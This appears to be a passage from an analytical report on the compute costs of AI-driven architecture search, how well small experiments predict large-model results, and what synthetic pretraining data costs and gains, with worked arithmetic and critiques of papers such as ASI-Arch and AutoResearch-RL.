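Testing the models takes little computation. ASI-Arch used 500 questions from each of about a dozen benchmarks. If each question had four possible answers of 100 tokens each, scoring them all would take less than a thousandth of the computation needed for training. Loading the tests and generating answers one token at a time could still take many minutes. Compilation could too, because the network's code must be translated into GPU instructions again for every new design. Crashed runs and repairs add to the total.

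How the team reserved its GPUs may matter most. If each experiment had a whole eight-GPU server, 5.6 GPU-hours would be only 42 minutes of real time. Compiling, training, testing and a repair or two could easily take that long, with most of the GPUs idle. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues do not break down the time.

The gap is smaller in the second stage. A run with 340 million parameters should take about 1.4 H100-hours but took about 25, or 17 times as much. The extra time per run rose from about 5.5 GPU-hours in the first stage to 24 in the second, so a fixed start-up delay cannot fully explain the gap. By the formula, the arithmetic for both stages should have taken about 720 GPU-hours in total, but they used 20,000. Formulas based on FLOP can therefore badly underestimate the GPU time that small experiments need, and better engineering might save ASI-Arch more GPU time than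 a better search strategy would.

### Do discoveries grow with computing power?

Liu and colleagues plot the number of state-of-the-art designs against GPU-hours, find a nearly straight line and call it the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery. But any search with a constant success rate produces a straight line:

expected discoveries = (GPU-hours ÷ GPU-hours per experiment) × success rate

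ASI-Arch made one discovery per 189 GPU-hours on average, and its total number of discoveries rose in a straight line with compute. The line would look the same if the system had learned nothing from its experiments and kept trying variations of DeltaNet. If its proposals had been improving, a growing share of them should have beaten the same baseline, and the line should have curved upwards.

The line shows that ASI-Arch was still finding designs that beat the baseline, which was not guaranteed, because a search can run out of them. But the line is a poor measure of progress, because the hundredth design to beat Gated DeltaNet by a point is much less useful than the first.

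The baseline was also easy to beat in the exploration stage, where 76% of the candidates passed. DeltaNet averaged 36.2% on the seven tests at this size, while random guessing would average about 37%. Models this small can barely answer the questions, so differences in their scores are mostly noise. With 500 questions per test, chance typically moves the average by about 0.8 points, twice the gap between DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet.

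Training loss is a more reliable guide at this scale, but the filter seems to have been imperfect there too. The results for small models list SpectralContextMixer, one of the 106 designs, as an improvement, although its loss of 5.15 is well above DeltaNet's 4.57. Either the figure is wrong or the design should have failed the first test.

Liu and colleagues also offer evidence that quality rose. Among the 50 best designs at any point, average loss kept falling and average benchmark scores kept rising, though the fitness score levelled off, which they attribute to the sigmoid. However, the top 50 will improve as the number of candidates grows, even if new candidates are no better than old ones. The top 50 are the best quarter of designs after 200 experiments and the best 3% after 1,773. If results followed a normal distribution, the average of the top 50 would rise from about 1.3 to 2.3 standard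 deviations above the mean for this reason alone. The average of each new batch would be a better test of whether the designs improved.

A language model also traced the parts of each design to their likely sources. In the 106 best designs, 44.8% of the parts came from ASI-Arch's analysis of its own experiments, compared with 37.7% in the rest. Only 6.6% of the parts in the best designs were original ideas, and most of the others came from published papers. This is some indirect evidence that learning from experiments helped, but it relies on a language model's judgement. Running ASI-Arch without its Analyst module would test this directly, but Liu and colleagues did not test the modules separately because each round of design took so many resources.

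*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* also does not compare its system with random search, although Li and Talwalkar had shown in 2019 how well random search can do. In Jimmc414's Hacker News thread of the same name, a commenter named yorwba made a similar objection, describing the reproducible part of the work as throwing many things at the wall to see what sticks. That description is harsh, but the straight-line relationship between computing time and discoveries does not rule it out.

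### Cheap experiments on one GPU

Karpathy's AutoResearch stops every run after five minutes, so a design with slow code completes fewer training steps, which affects its score.

Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, made two changes to Karpathy's program. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning on the results of its own edits, and they stopped weak runs early. Every 30 seconds, a program fits a curve to the loss so far:

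predicted loss at time t = a × t⁻ᵇ + c

It extends the curve to the five-minute mark and ends the run if the predicted result is clearly worse than the best one so far, with some allowance for noise. This stopped 54% of the runs, after 38% of their allotted time on average. The average run should therefore have taken about two-thirds of the five minutes, which would allow 1.5 times as many experiments per hour. Jain and colleagues report a gain of 1.35 times, but the gain in their experiment counts is smaller, with 101 in about eight hours compared with 93 for random search. Training the agent between experiments may have used up the time saved.

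They measured progress by the best result, in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text with the model's predictions. Lower is better. The human starting point scored 2.847, random search reached 2.791 and the trained agent 2.681. Longer runs brought further improvements:

| Running time | Experiments | Best bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 hours | 101 | 2.681 |
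| About 16 hours | 205 | 2.661 |
| About 48 hours | 618 | 2.634 |
| About 168 hours | 2,147 | 2.608 |

The first 101 experiments improved the score by 0.166, and the next 2,046 by only 0.073. This is compatible with ASI-Arch's straight line, because a search can keep finding designs above a fixed threshold at a steady rate while its best design improves ever more slowly. For a developer who wants one good model, the best design matters more than the number above the threshold.

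Jain and colleagues say they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights, but Anthropic has not released Sonnet 4's weights. Without an explanation of how they did this, the advantage they report for the trained agent needs independent confirmation.

### Ten weeks with one agent

Diminishing returns also appear in a more detailed record of a single agent's work. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had the agent improve a vision transformer, a network that applies attention to images. They chose an unusual version in which attention compares channels (the features the network detects) rather than positions in the image, so that the agent could not rely on standard recipes.

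The agent ran one experiment at a time and kept a change only if it beat the best design so far. Over ten weeks, it submitted about 150 jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would cost about $4,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. Half of the substantive runs took less than about two and a half hours, but the longest took six days.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first change the agent tried contributed 21.4 of those 27 points by adding a small feedforward network, a standard part of most transformers, to each attention block. The first 13 experiments produced most of the first phase's gains. The remaining 29, about two-thirds of the phase, produced six improvements averaging 0.17 points each, or about one point in total.

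People then gave the agent access to research papers and let it make more changes to the code. The share of its experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the agent began to find improvements again. Safdar and Saadeldin think this wider range of action mattered more than the underlying model's ability, which stayed the same. Since several things changed at once in a single run, they cannot tell how much each change contributed.

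Progress nearly stopped when the agent moved on to ImageNet. Two of 18 experiments succeeded, and together they raised accuracy by 0.26 points. The agent wrote in its notes to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another small variation on the current design. The team ended the project rather than spend another week of H100 time confirming such a small gain.

Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of this caution on the rule that kept only immediate improvements. AutoResearch uses the same rule. ASI-Arch draws on a pool of 50 designs, which may help it avoid getting stuck. Its success rate is not comparable with Safdar and Saadeldin's, because their agent had to beat its own best result each time, so every success made the next one harder, while ASI-Arch's designs had to beat fixed baselines.

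The agent also had to retest some of its early findings, which added to the cost. Three training settings it had chosen on CIFAR-10 were wrong for a larger model on CIFAR-100. One was mixup, which blends pairs of training images. It reduced accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points for the larger model on CIFAR-100. The agent started to retest such choices only after a person told it to.

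### What the agents themselves cost

Few papers publish the cost of running their agents, though the language model accounted for 22% of AgentNAS's budget. ASI-Arch used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which ran on other companies' chips, so its 20,000 GPU-hours presumably exclude the computing those models used.

The table shows roughly how many tokens an agent could use before they cost as much as the experiment it was running, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and an average price of $3 per million tokens.

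| | GPU-hours per experiment | GPU cost | Tokens for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch, exploration | 5.6 | $11 | 3.8 million |
| ASI-Arch, larger models | 25 | $50 | 17 million |
| AutoResearch-RL, one week | 0.08 | $0.16 | 52,000 |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | about 21 | $41 | 14 million |

An ASI-Arch experiment needs separate language-model calls to write the design, check it, run the training, judge the result and analyse it. Even if these calls used 500,000 tokens in total, they would cost $1.50, or about an eighth of the cost of the GPU time in the exploration stage. To save tokens, Safdar and Saadeldin made their agent end its turn as soon as it submitted a job, so it used none while a network trained for hours or days.

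For five-minute experiments, the agent can easily cost more than the GPU. AutoResearch-RL's agent can read up to 64,000 tokens of code and past results before each edit, which would cost 19 cents at the assumed price. ASI-Arch's agents would also cost more than its GPUs if its exploration runs took the five minutes implied by the arithmetic. GPU time for all 1,773 runs would cost about $300, while the agents, at 500,000 tokens per experiment, would cost about $2,700.

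## Do results from small experiments hold in large models?

An AI company with 10,000 H100s could do about 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a month at 40% utilisation. That is enough to try a thousand designs if tests using a thousandth of that compute reliably show which designs will work in a large model, but only one if a full-size run is needed. ASI-Arch's staged tests don't show whether small-scale results hold in large models, because they stopped at 340 million parameters.

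### Scaling laws and crossing curves

Loss usually falls in a regular way as developers train larger models on more text. A scaling law describes this with a formula fitted to a series of training runs:

loss = E + k ÷ C^α

C is training compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows, at a rate set by the exponent α. If α is 0.09, using ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss.

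The formula comes from a longer one that treats the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, separately:

loss = E + a ÷ N^p + b ÷ D^q

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. If a developer always chooses the model size and amount of text that minimize the sum of the two fractions, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent α = pq ÷ (p + q). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated p as 0.34 and q as 0.28 in their 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law, so α is about 0.15.

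Designs can differ in both k and α, so their curves can cross. The table gives the reducible loss of two hypothetical designs. Design X has an exponent of 0.07. Design Y has an exponent of 0.09 but starts with a higher loss.

| Training compute | Design X | Design Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.35 | 2.71 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.65 | 0.52 |

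At 10¹⁸ FLOP, Y needs 2.9 times as much compute to match X, so a researcher who tests both at that size will drop Y. The curves cross at about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the size of the billion-parameter run used earlier as an example. At 10²⁵ FLOP, X would need 26 times as much compute to match Y.

Testing at two sizes gives some sign that Y may overtake in larger models, since its gap shrinks from 15% at 10¹⁷ FLOP to 10% at 10¹⁸. With exact measurements, the researcher could calculate where the curves cross. But if Y's loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP came out 1% too high, the calculated crossing would move from 1.2 × 10²⁰ to about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A slightly wrong learning rate could easily cause an error of that size.

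### Ladders and muP

Developers therefore train a ladder of models for each design, varying the size but usually keeping the ratio of text to parameters fixed. They fit a curve to each design's results and compare the curves at the size they intend to build. To predict benchmark scores as well as loss, they often add a second curve that converts loss into accuracy, as Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did in *DataDecide*. Any error in the predicted loss then carries over into the predicted accuracy.

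Each rung of the ladder also needs suitable hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate. A good design can score lower than a weaker one if its learning rate is wrong, and tuning the learning rate on the full-size model would use up the compute the ladder is supposed to save.

One solution is maximal update parametrisation, or muP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It adjusts hyperparameters according to a network's width, so that the best settings for a narrow network can be converted into roughly the best settings for a wide one. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer below. A training step moves the weights on those signals in a coordinated way, so the same learning rate changes the sum more in a wide network than in a narrow one. With Adam, the usual method for updating weights, muP compensates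 by lowering the hidden layers' learning rate in proportion to the increase in width. If 0.008 works best at a width of 256, a network 16 times as wide would use 0.0005. muP also adjusts the starting weights and the output layer.

Some teams instead find the best learning rate at several small sizes and fit a curve to those values. Either method gives a large model reasonable settings, but neither shows whether the design will still outperform the alternatives at that size.

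### Where past gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much of the past improvement in language models appears at small scale. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Their ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part at a time) used a small transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models. They replaced its components with older ones, including the normalisation and the method of updating weights, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to transformers from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token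 at a time, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each:

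transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 ÷ C^0.067

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Removing the newer changes to the transformer barely altered its scaling exponent (0.089), so those changes help about equally at every size tested.

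If the curves are extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, switching to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, and a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and text gives a further 3.7-fold gain. With the gains that do not depend on scale, the total is about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. The estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times as large as this total.

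Small experiments misled developers about how to divide compute between model parameters and training text. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law implied that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. The Chinchilla study found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models Kaplan's team had used, and to details such as leaving some parameters out of the count. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 at 10²³ FLOP.

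### Finding the next transformer cheaply

Any realistic test would have shown that the transformer was better, because the two fitted curves meet near 10¹³ FLOP, a thousandth of the smallest compute in the fits. But a small test would have understated its eventual advantage, and a team choosing among many modest improvements might have given it low priority. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility of methods that, like Design Y, do worse in small models and better in large ones. Limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful.

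The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, or 576 GPU-hours. Tiny models were therefore enough to detect the difference in slope, at least for researchers who already knew which two designs to compare. But the largest of these runs used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 depend on extrapolating the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, while holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changes the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The claim that gains from the transformer grow with scale is therefore much better supported than any particular total.

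*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that scale matters even more than these figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites studies that put the gain at 7 times at 10²² FLOP or 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, and rising with compute in both cases. It also cites a claim that filtering low-quality text out of training data helps small models but harms sufficiently large ones. If that is right, a developer who tested filtering only on a small model would wrongly adopt it for a very large one.

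Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, Forethought calculated that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with every 7 months with the historical growth in compute. Most of the progress at fixed compute still came from the invention of the transformer, a gain that can't be repeated.

Even so, progress with a fixed stock of chips need not be slow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for different methods. Forethought adds that each increase in compute may open up a new set of useful methods, so a company whose chip supply stops growing at today's level might still have many to find. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is backed by a measurement of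 how many such methods exist.

### How often small tests pick the winner

The best measurements of agreement between small and large models concern training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, covering every combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds (different starting weights and orders of the data). The recipes differed in their sources and in how strictly they filtered the text. For each of the 300 pairs of recipes, the team checked whether the one that did better in a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters.

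Comparing recipes on models of 150 million parameters identified the better one in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Each such run takes about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight methods of extrapolating from curves fitted to several sizes, but none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one small size. Such a ranking can't show that two recipes will change places at a larger size, so its success suggests that relatively few pairs did. The fitted curves often crossed, but it was hard to tell real crossings from noise.

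Agreement between small and large models depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models gave a useful ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the compute that some other tests required. On BoolQ, which accounted for much of ASI-Arch's lead over DeltaNet, the ranking became informative only once the full-size, billion-parameter models were partway through training. Magnusson and colleagues compared data rather than architectures, but their BoolQ result is another reason to doubt ASI-Arch's lead.

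*Signal and Noise* (2025) offers a likely explanation for such differences. The ranking of candidates is more likely to change between small and large models if their benchmark scores are close together or vary a lot by chance. Even at 1 billion parameters, repeating a run with another seed could change a recipe's accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

One remedy is to measure how much probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of counting how often it chooses that answer. A small model may raise the probability of the right answer from 5% to 10% and still choose a wrong one, so its accuracy doesn't change. With probabilities, small models using 0.01% of the target compute could predict the winner in over 80% of pairs on several benchmarks, including two programming tests. The change did not help on two mathematics tests. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) likewise found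 that the losses of small models could closely track those of large ones, even on tasks where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. The match was weaker on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

Tests of data mixtures, which vary the shares of web pages, code and other text, also give mixed results. In *Olmix* (2026), proxies with more than 15 million parameters ranked mixtures in nearly the same order as models with 1 billion parameters. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) compared 55 mixtures. Even its smallest proxies predicted the ranking at 510 million parameters well when the target was loss on ordinary web text. Accuracy depended on the target, so a proxy that works for one purpose may fail for another.

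Training settings can also make small experiments misleading. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which drew on more than 20,000 training runs, found that choosing data with small models trained at standard learning rates could leave the large model's loss more than 0.25 above the best available. That is more than the gap between X and Y at 10¹⁸ FLOP in the worked example above. Training the small models at very low learning rates made their rankings much more reliable. This change takes no extra GPU time, so at least some failures of small experiments came from poor method, not scale itself.

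### Tuning small models

Poor tuning may also explain why many researchers distrust small tests of architectures. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. At each size, they tried random combinations of hyperparameters and used the best result. With 4 combinations, the results followed no visible law, and with 16 they were too noisy to fit one reliably. A law appeared with 64, but an accurate fit required 256.

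Small models need so many trials because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of including a good combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. A quick comparison of two tiny models may mostly reflect which one happened to get suitable settings.

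Thorough tuning is affordable at this scale. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, one run at 1 billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used about 1,500 small runs to compare two positions for the normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a transformer at a steady size. The original design put these layers after the point where each block's output joins the main signal ("post-norm"), and most later models put them before the block ("pre-norm"). By these ratios, the 1,500 runs cost about as much as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters, or roughly $800 at the earlier price of $170 each. The true cost was probably higher, since small models use GPUs inefficiently.

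Pre-norm was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes tested, which agrees with the choice the field took nearly three years to settle on. The winner at very large scale was less clear. Post-norm appeared to overtake at some larger size if each design had its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both had the same one, and the small runs were not enough to determine which assumption was right. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm partly because it was easier to tune, and they already knew the accepted answer.

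Their demand for thorough tuning is also relevant to Gundlach and colleagues' results. Gundlach's team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, using only a twentieth of the normal amount of text, and left the other settings fixed. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers, since few researchers have worked on scaling LSTMs.

### Could AI researchers improve the predictions?

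Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this question mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate to some extent from very small scales, and further research could improve these predictions. AI agents seem well suited to part of that research, since they can tune hundreds of small models without getting bored.

Small tests that better predict results in large models could save a developer many large trials. Suppose that one idea in twenty would improve a large model, and that a small test is right 80% of the time for good and bad ideas alike. Out of 1,000 ideas, 40 of the 50 good ones would pass, along with 190 of the 950 bad ones. The developer would need an average of 5.75 large trials for each success, compared with 20 if it tested ideas at random. If the small test were right 95% of the time, it would need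 only two. For a developer that spends most of its research compute on large trials, that improvement would help almost as much as tripling its chips.

New methods of predicting large models' performance from small experiments are hard to test. Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 H100-hours to build a set of models for testing predictions at 1 billion parameters. The same set with ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take about 82 million H100-hours, or $164 million at $2 an hour, and its largest models would still be far smaller than the leading commercial ones. AI researchers could propose thousands of new prediction formulas, but they would need large training runs to find out which ones work.

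A successful method would pay back this cost over many later experiments. The largest developers already train big models to sell, and those runs let them check their predictions of a model's loss. But a company normally trains only its chosen design at full size, so it never learns whether a rejected design would have done better.

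## What does synthetic training data cost, and when does more stop helping?

A larger training run needs more text as well as more GPUs. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 6 trillion tokens, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP about 58 trillion. Although companies can order more chips, they cannot get people to write ten times as much text.

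Villalobos and colleagues projected in 2024 that public human-written text would fall short of what continued scaling requires. Yu and Xiong (2026) go further in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, arguing that compute is no longer the main bottleneck for leading developers. That is hard to reconcile with the GPU shortage at OpenAI, although a company can be short of both compute and data.

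The cheapest way to get more out of limited text is to train on it several times. In one of Yu and Xiong's experiments, a model with 400 million parameters stopped improving after about 14 passes through 0.8 billion tokens. By then it did as well as a model that had read 6.6 billion different tokens once. Synthetic data gives the model new text to train on, but generating it takes GPU time.

### Where synthetic text comes from

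A developer can ask a model to write text from scratch, for example a textbook chapter on a given topic. Microsoft used this method for its early Phi models. All the facts come from what the generating model learned in training, so its errors and gaps pass into the new text.

In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document, such as a web page, in clearer prose or turns it into questions and answers. A fairly small model can do this because the facts are already in the document. DatologyAI (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, calls rephrasing the dominant approach and lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models that used it. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the method's success.

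In distillation, a stronger model produces answers and reasoning for a weaker one to imitate. This can teach skills that web pages rarely show, such as working through a problem step by step. But a company that has the strongest model has no stronger one to distill.

These methods overlap. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 133 million tokens of examples, which the team used to train smaller models to write the corpus's questions, reasoning and answers. Most of the facts came from Wikipedia.

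Training data that a large model writes from scratch also transfers some of its knowledge to a small one, but this may not be the main reason the data helps. DatologyAI found that simple summaries of web pages could be as effective for training as Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a model wrote from scratch. Much of the benefit may come from packing more information into each token.

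### The ratio of generation cost to training cost

Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the generator, and training on it takes about 6 FLOP per parameter of the new model. The comparison also depends on how much text the developer throws away and how often the new model reads the rest. Let

- G be the generator's active parameters,
- N be the trained model's active parameters,
- k be the share of the output that the developer keeps, and
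- e be the number of passes over the kept text.

To end up with D tokens, the generator has to write D ÷ k, which takes 2 × G × D ÷ k FLOP. Training on those D tokens e times takes 6 × N × D × e. Dividing the first by the second removes D:

generation FLOP ÷ training FLOP = G ÷ (3 × N × k × e)

For GPU time, the developer also has to allow for utilisation:

generation GPU-hours ÷ training GPU-hours = FLOP ratio × (training utilisation ÷ generation utilisation)

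If an 8-billion-parameter model generates training text for a model with 13 billion active parameters, generation takes 21% as many FLOP as training (8 ÷ 39). This rises to 41% if the developer rejects half the text, and falls to 10% if the developer also trains the model on the remaining half four times. If generation achieves only half the utilisation of training, each percentage doubles when measured in GPU-hours.

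The formula leaves out the text that the generator reads. A rephraser has to process the original page first, which roughly doubles the FLOP if that page is as long as the new version. GPU time increases by less, because a chip can process all the tokens of the original page together but has to generate the new ones one at a time. A model that checks the output adds more processing, since it has to read the new version.

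As a large example, suppose an 8-billion-parameter model generates 8 trillion tokens and the developer keeps them all. Generating them takes 2 × 8 billion × 8 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20% utilisation, that is about 180,000 H100-hours, or $360,000 at $2 an hour.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real project of this size. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion active parameters. Training the model on 17 trillion tokens in total takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares that figure with the compute needed to obtain 8 trillion tokens in different ways, again assuming 20% utilisation and excluding the generator's input tokens.

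| Generator | Share kept | H100-hours | Cost | Compared with Trinity Large's training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | all | 67,000 | $135,000 | 4% |
| 8 billion | all | 180,000 | $360,000 | 10% |
| 8 billion | half | 360,000 | $720,000 | 19% |
| 8 billion | a tenth | 1.8 million | $3.6 million | 97% |
| 70 billion | all | 1.6 million | $3.1 million | 84% |
| 70 billion | a tenth | 15.7 million | $31 million | 840% |

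Synthetic data costs little compared with the training run if the generator is small and the filtering is light. With either a large generator or very strict filtering, the data can cost about as much as the training run, and with both it will cost far more.

### What developers have spent

Arcee's report lists about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code in Trinity Large's synthetic data. It does not give the GPU time used to produce them or the size of the generators. The table's lower estimates are probably the most accurate, because rephrasing works with small generators.

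The SYNTH team reported that producing its final corpus took 6,144.6 H100-hours, or 77 GPU-hours per billion tokens. At $2 an hour, that is about $12,300. The generator that wrote the questions had 12 billion parameters. If the others were the same size, the formula predicts only 34 GPU-hours per billion tokens at 20% utilisation. Processing input probably accounts for part of the difference, since the generator had to read a question and two passages before writing each answer. At SYNTH's rate, 8 trillion tokens would take about 610,000 H100-hours, more than three times the estimate for the 8-billion-parameter generator.

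The whole project took 16,044 H100-hours, including 4,936 for training models and 10,804 for generating text. More than 4,600 of the generation hours produced text that was not used in the final corpus. These hours add to the budget just as rejected text does, because the team had to pay for trial versions before it had a good recipe. The total excludes 81,264 calls to Gemini, which would have cost about $1,300 at an assumed $10 per million output tokens, compared with $32,000 for the GPUs.

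When more models train on the same synthetic corpus, each accounts for a smaller share of the computing used to produce it. *It's All Training* compares three models with 600 million parameters and the same architecture. The SYNTH model took 843 GPU-hours to train, plus 1,536 for its share of the corpus, which was split evenly among four models. The total of 2,379 GPU-hours is more than twice the 945 for the model trained on Wikipedia or the 1,019 for the one trained on educational PDFs. If only one model had used SYNTH, its total would have been nearly 7,000.

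The extra GPU time did produce a better model. It answered 42.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the other two scored 26.1% and 25.1%, about what guessing would give. However, the team held training steps fixed rather than total compute. A fairer comparison would have given the other models the GPU time used to write SYNTH, though they scored so poorly that this seems unlikely to have closed the gap.

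Yu and Xiong's method, SynPro, uses a smaller share of its compute on data. It trains a model on a limited set of human-written documents and rewrites of them until the model stops improving on a separate set of tasks. A generator with about 1 billion parameters produces the rewrites. When improvement stops, SynPro trains this generator by reinforcement learning to write text that is clear, faithful to the source and useful to the current model. The improved generator then rewrites the documents again, and SynPro adds the new versions to the training set.

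Measuring usefulness directly would mean training the model on each piece of text to see whether it helped. SynPro reverses the test:

usefulness = loss on the text before training on the separate tasks − loss on it afterwards

If training a model on the tasks makes a text easier for it to predict, training on that text will probably help it with the tasks. The program needs to train on the tasks only once. It can then score each new text by running it through the versions of the model from before and after that training.

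| H100-hours | 400 million parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training the generator | 26 | 29 |
| Writing the text | 33 | 89 |
| Training the model | 162 | 496 |
| Total | 221 | 614 |
| Share spent on data | 26.7% | 19.2% |

The share fell because the trained model grew while the generator stayed the same size, as the formula predicts. Training on each rewritten document many times also kept the share low. The smaller model trained on 48 billion tokens, 60 times as many as the original documents contained.

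These percentages understate the extra computing time SynPro needs, because the models also trained for longer than they would have without it. Based on Yu and Xiong's figures, training the 400-million-parameter model on repeated text until it stopped improving would have taken about 37 GPU-hours, and SynPro used six times that. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, SynPro used 1.8 times as many GPU-hours as training on repeated text would have.

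Larger projects can use far more GPU time than SYNTH or SynPro did. The synthetic data for Olmo 3 took 4.87 million GPU-hours, though on AMD chips.

### How much synthetic text helps

The largest controlled comparison of synthetic data, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), used over 70,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours for its main experiments alone. The team trained about 600 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed ordinary web text with three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear prose, pages turned into questions and answers, and textbook chapters written from keywords. They then measured loss on a varied set of English text.

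Models trained only on rephrased pages learned no faster than models trained on web text, and those trained only on textbooks did clearly worse. Mixing synthetic text with web text worked much better. Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast when the data budget was large.

Textbooks were useful only in smaller amounts. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds did not. Kang and colleagues then tried finer divisions in about 400 further runs. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. Adding more synthetic text can therefore stop helping even when the developer has plenty of GPU time to generate it.

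The fivefold to tenfold gain is in training compute alone, and is smaller when the generator's compute is included. Suppose that a model with 1 billion parameters would need 100 billion tokens of web text, which takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With a fivefold gain, it needs 20 billion tokens, and training takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But a 7-billion-parameter generator has to read about 6.7 billion tokens and write about as many, which takes another 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total is about half the original, so the overall gain is about twofold. For a model with 13 billion parameters and the same amounts of text, the gain would be about 4.5-fold, because training takes more compute while the generator uses the same amount.

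It is less certain that the fivefold gain would persist in larger models. When Kang and colleagues extended their curves to models of up to 400 billion parameters, with the amount of text fixed at 50 billion tokens, pure rephrased text fell behind web text and the benefit of textbooks shrank. The curves are based on models of at most 3 billion parameters, so they have the same weakness as other predictions from small experiments.

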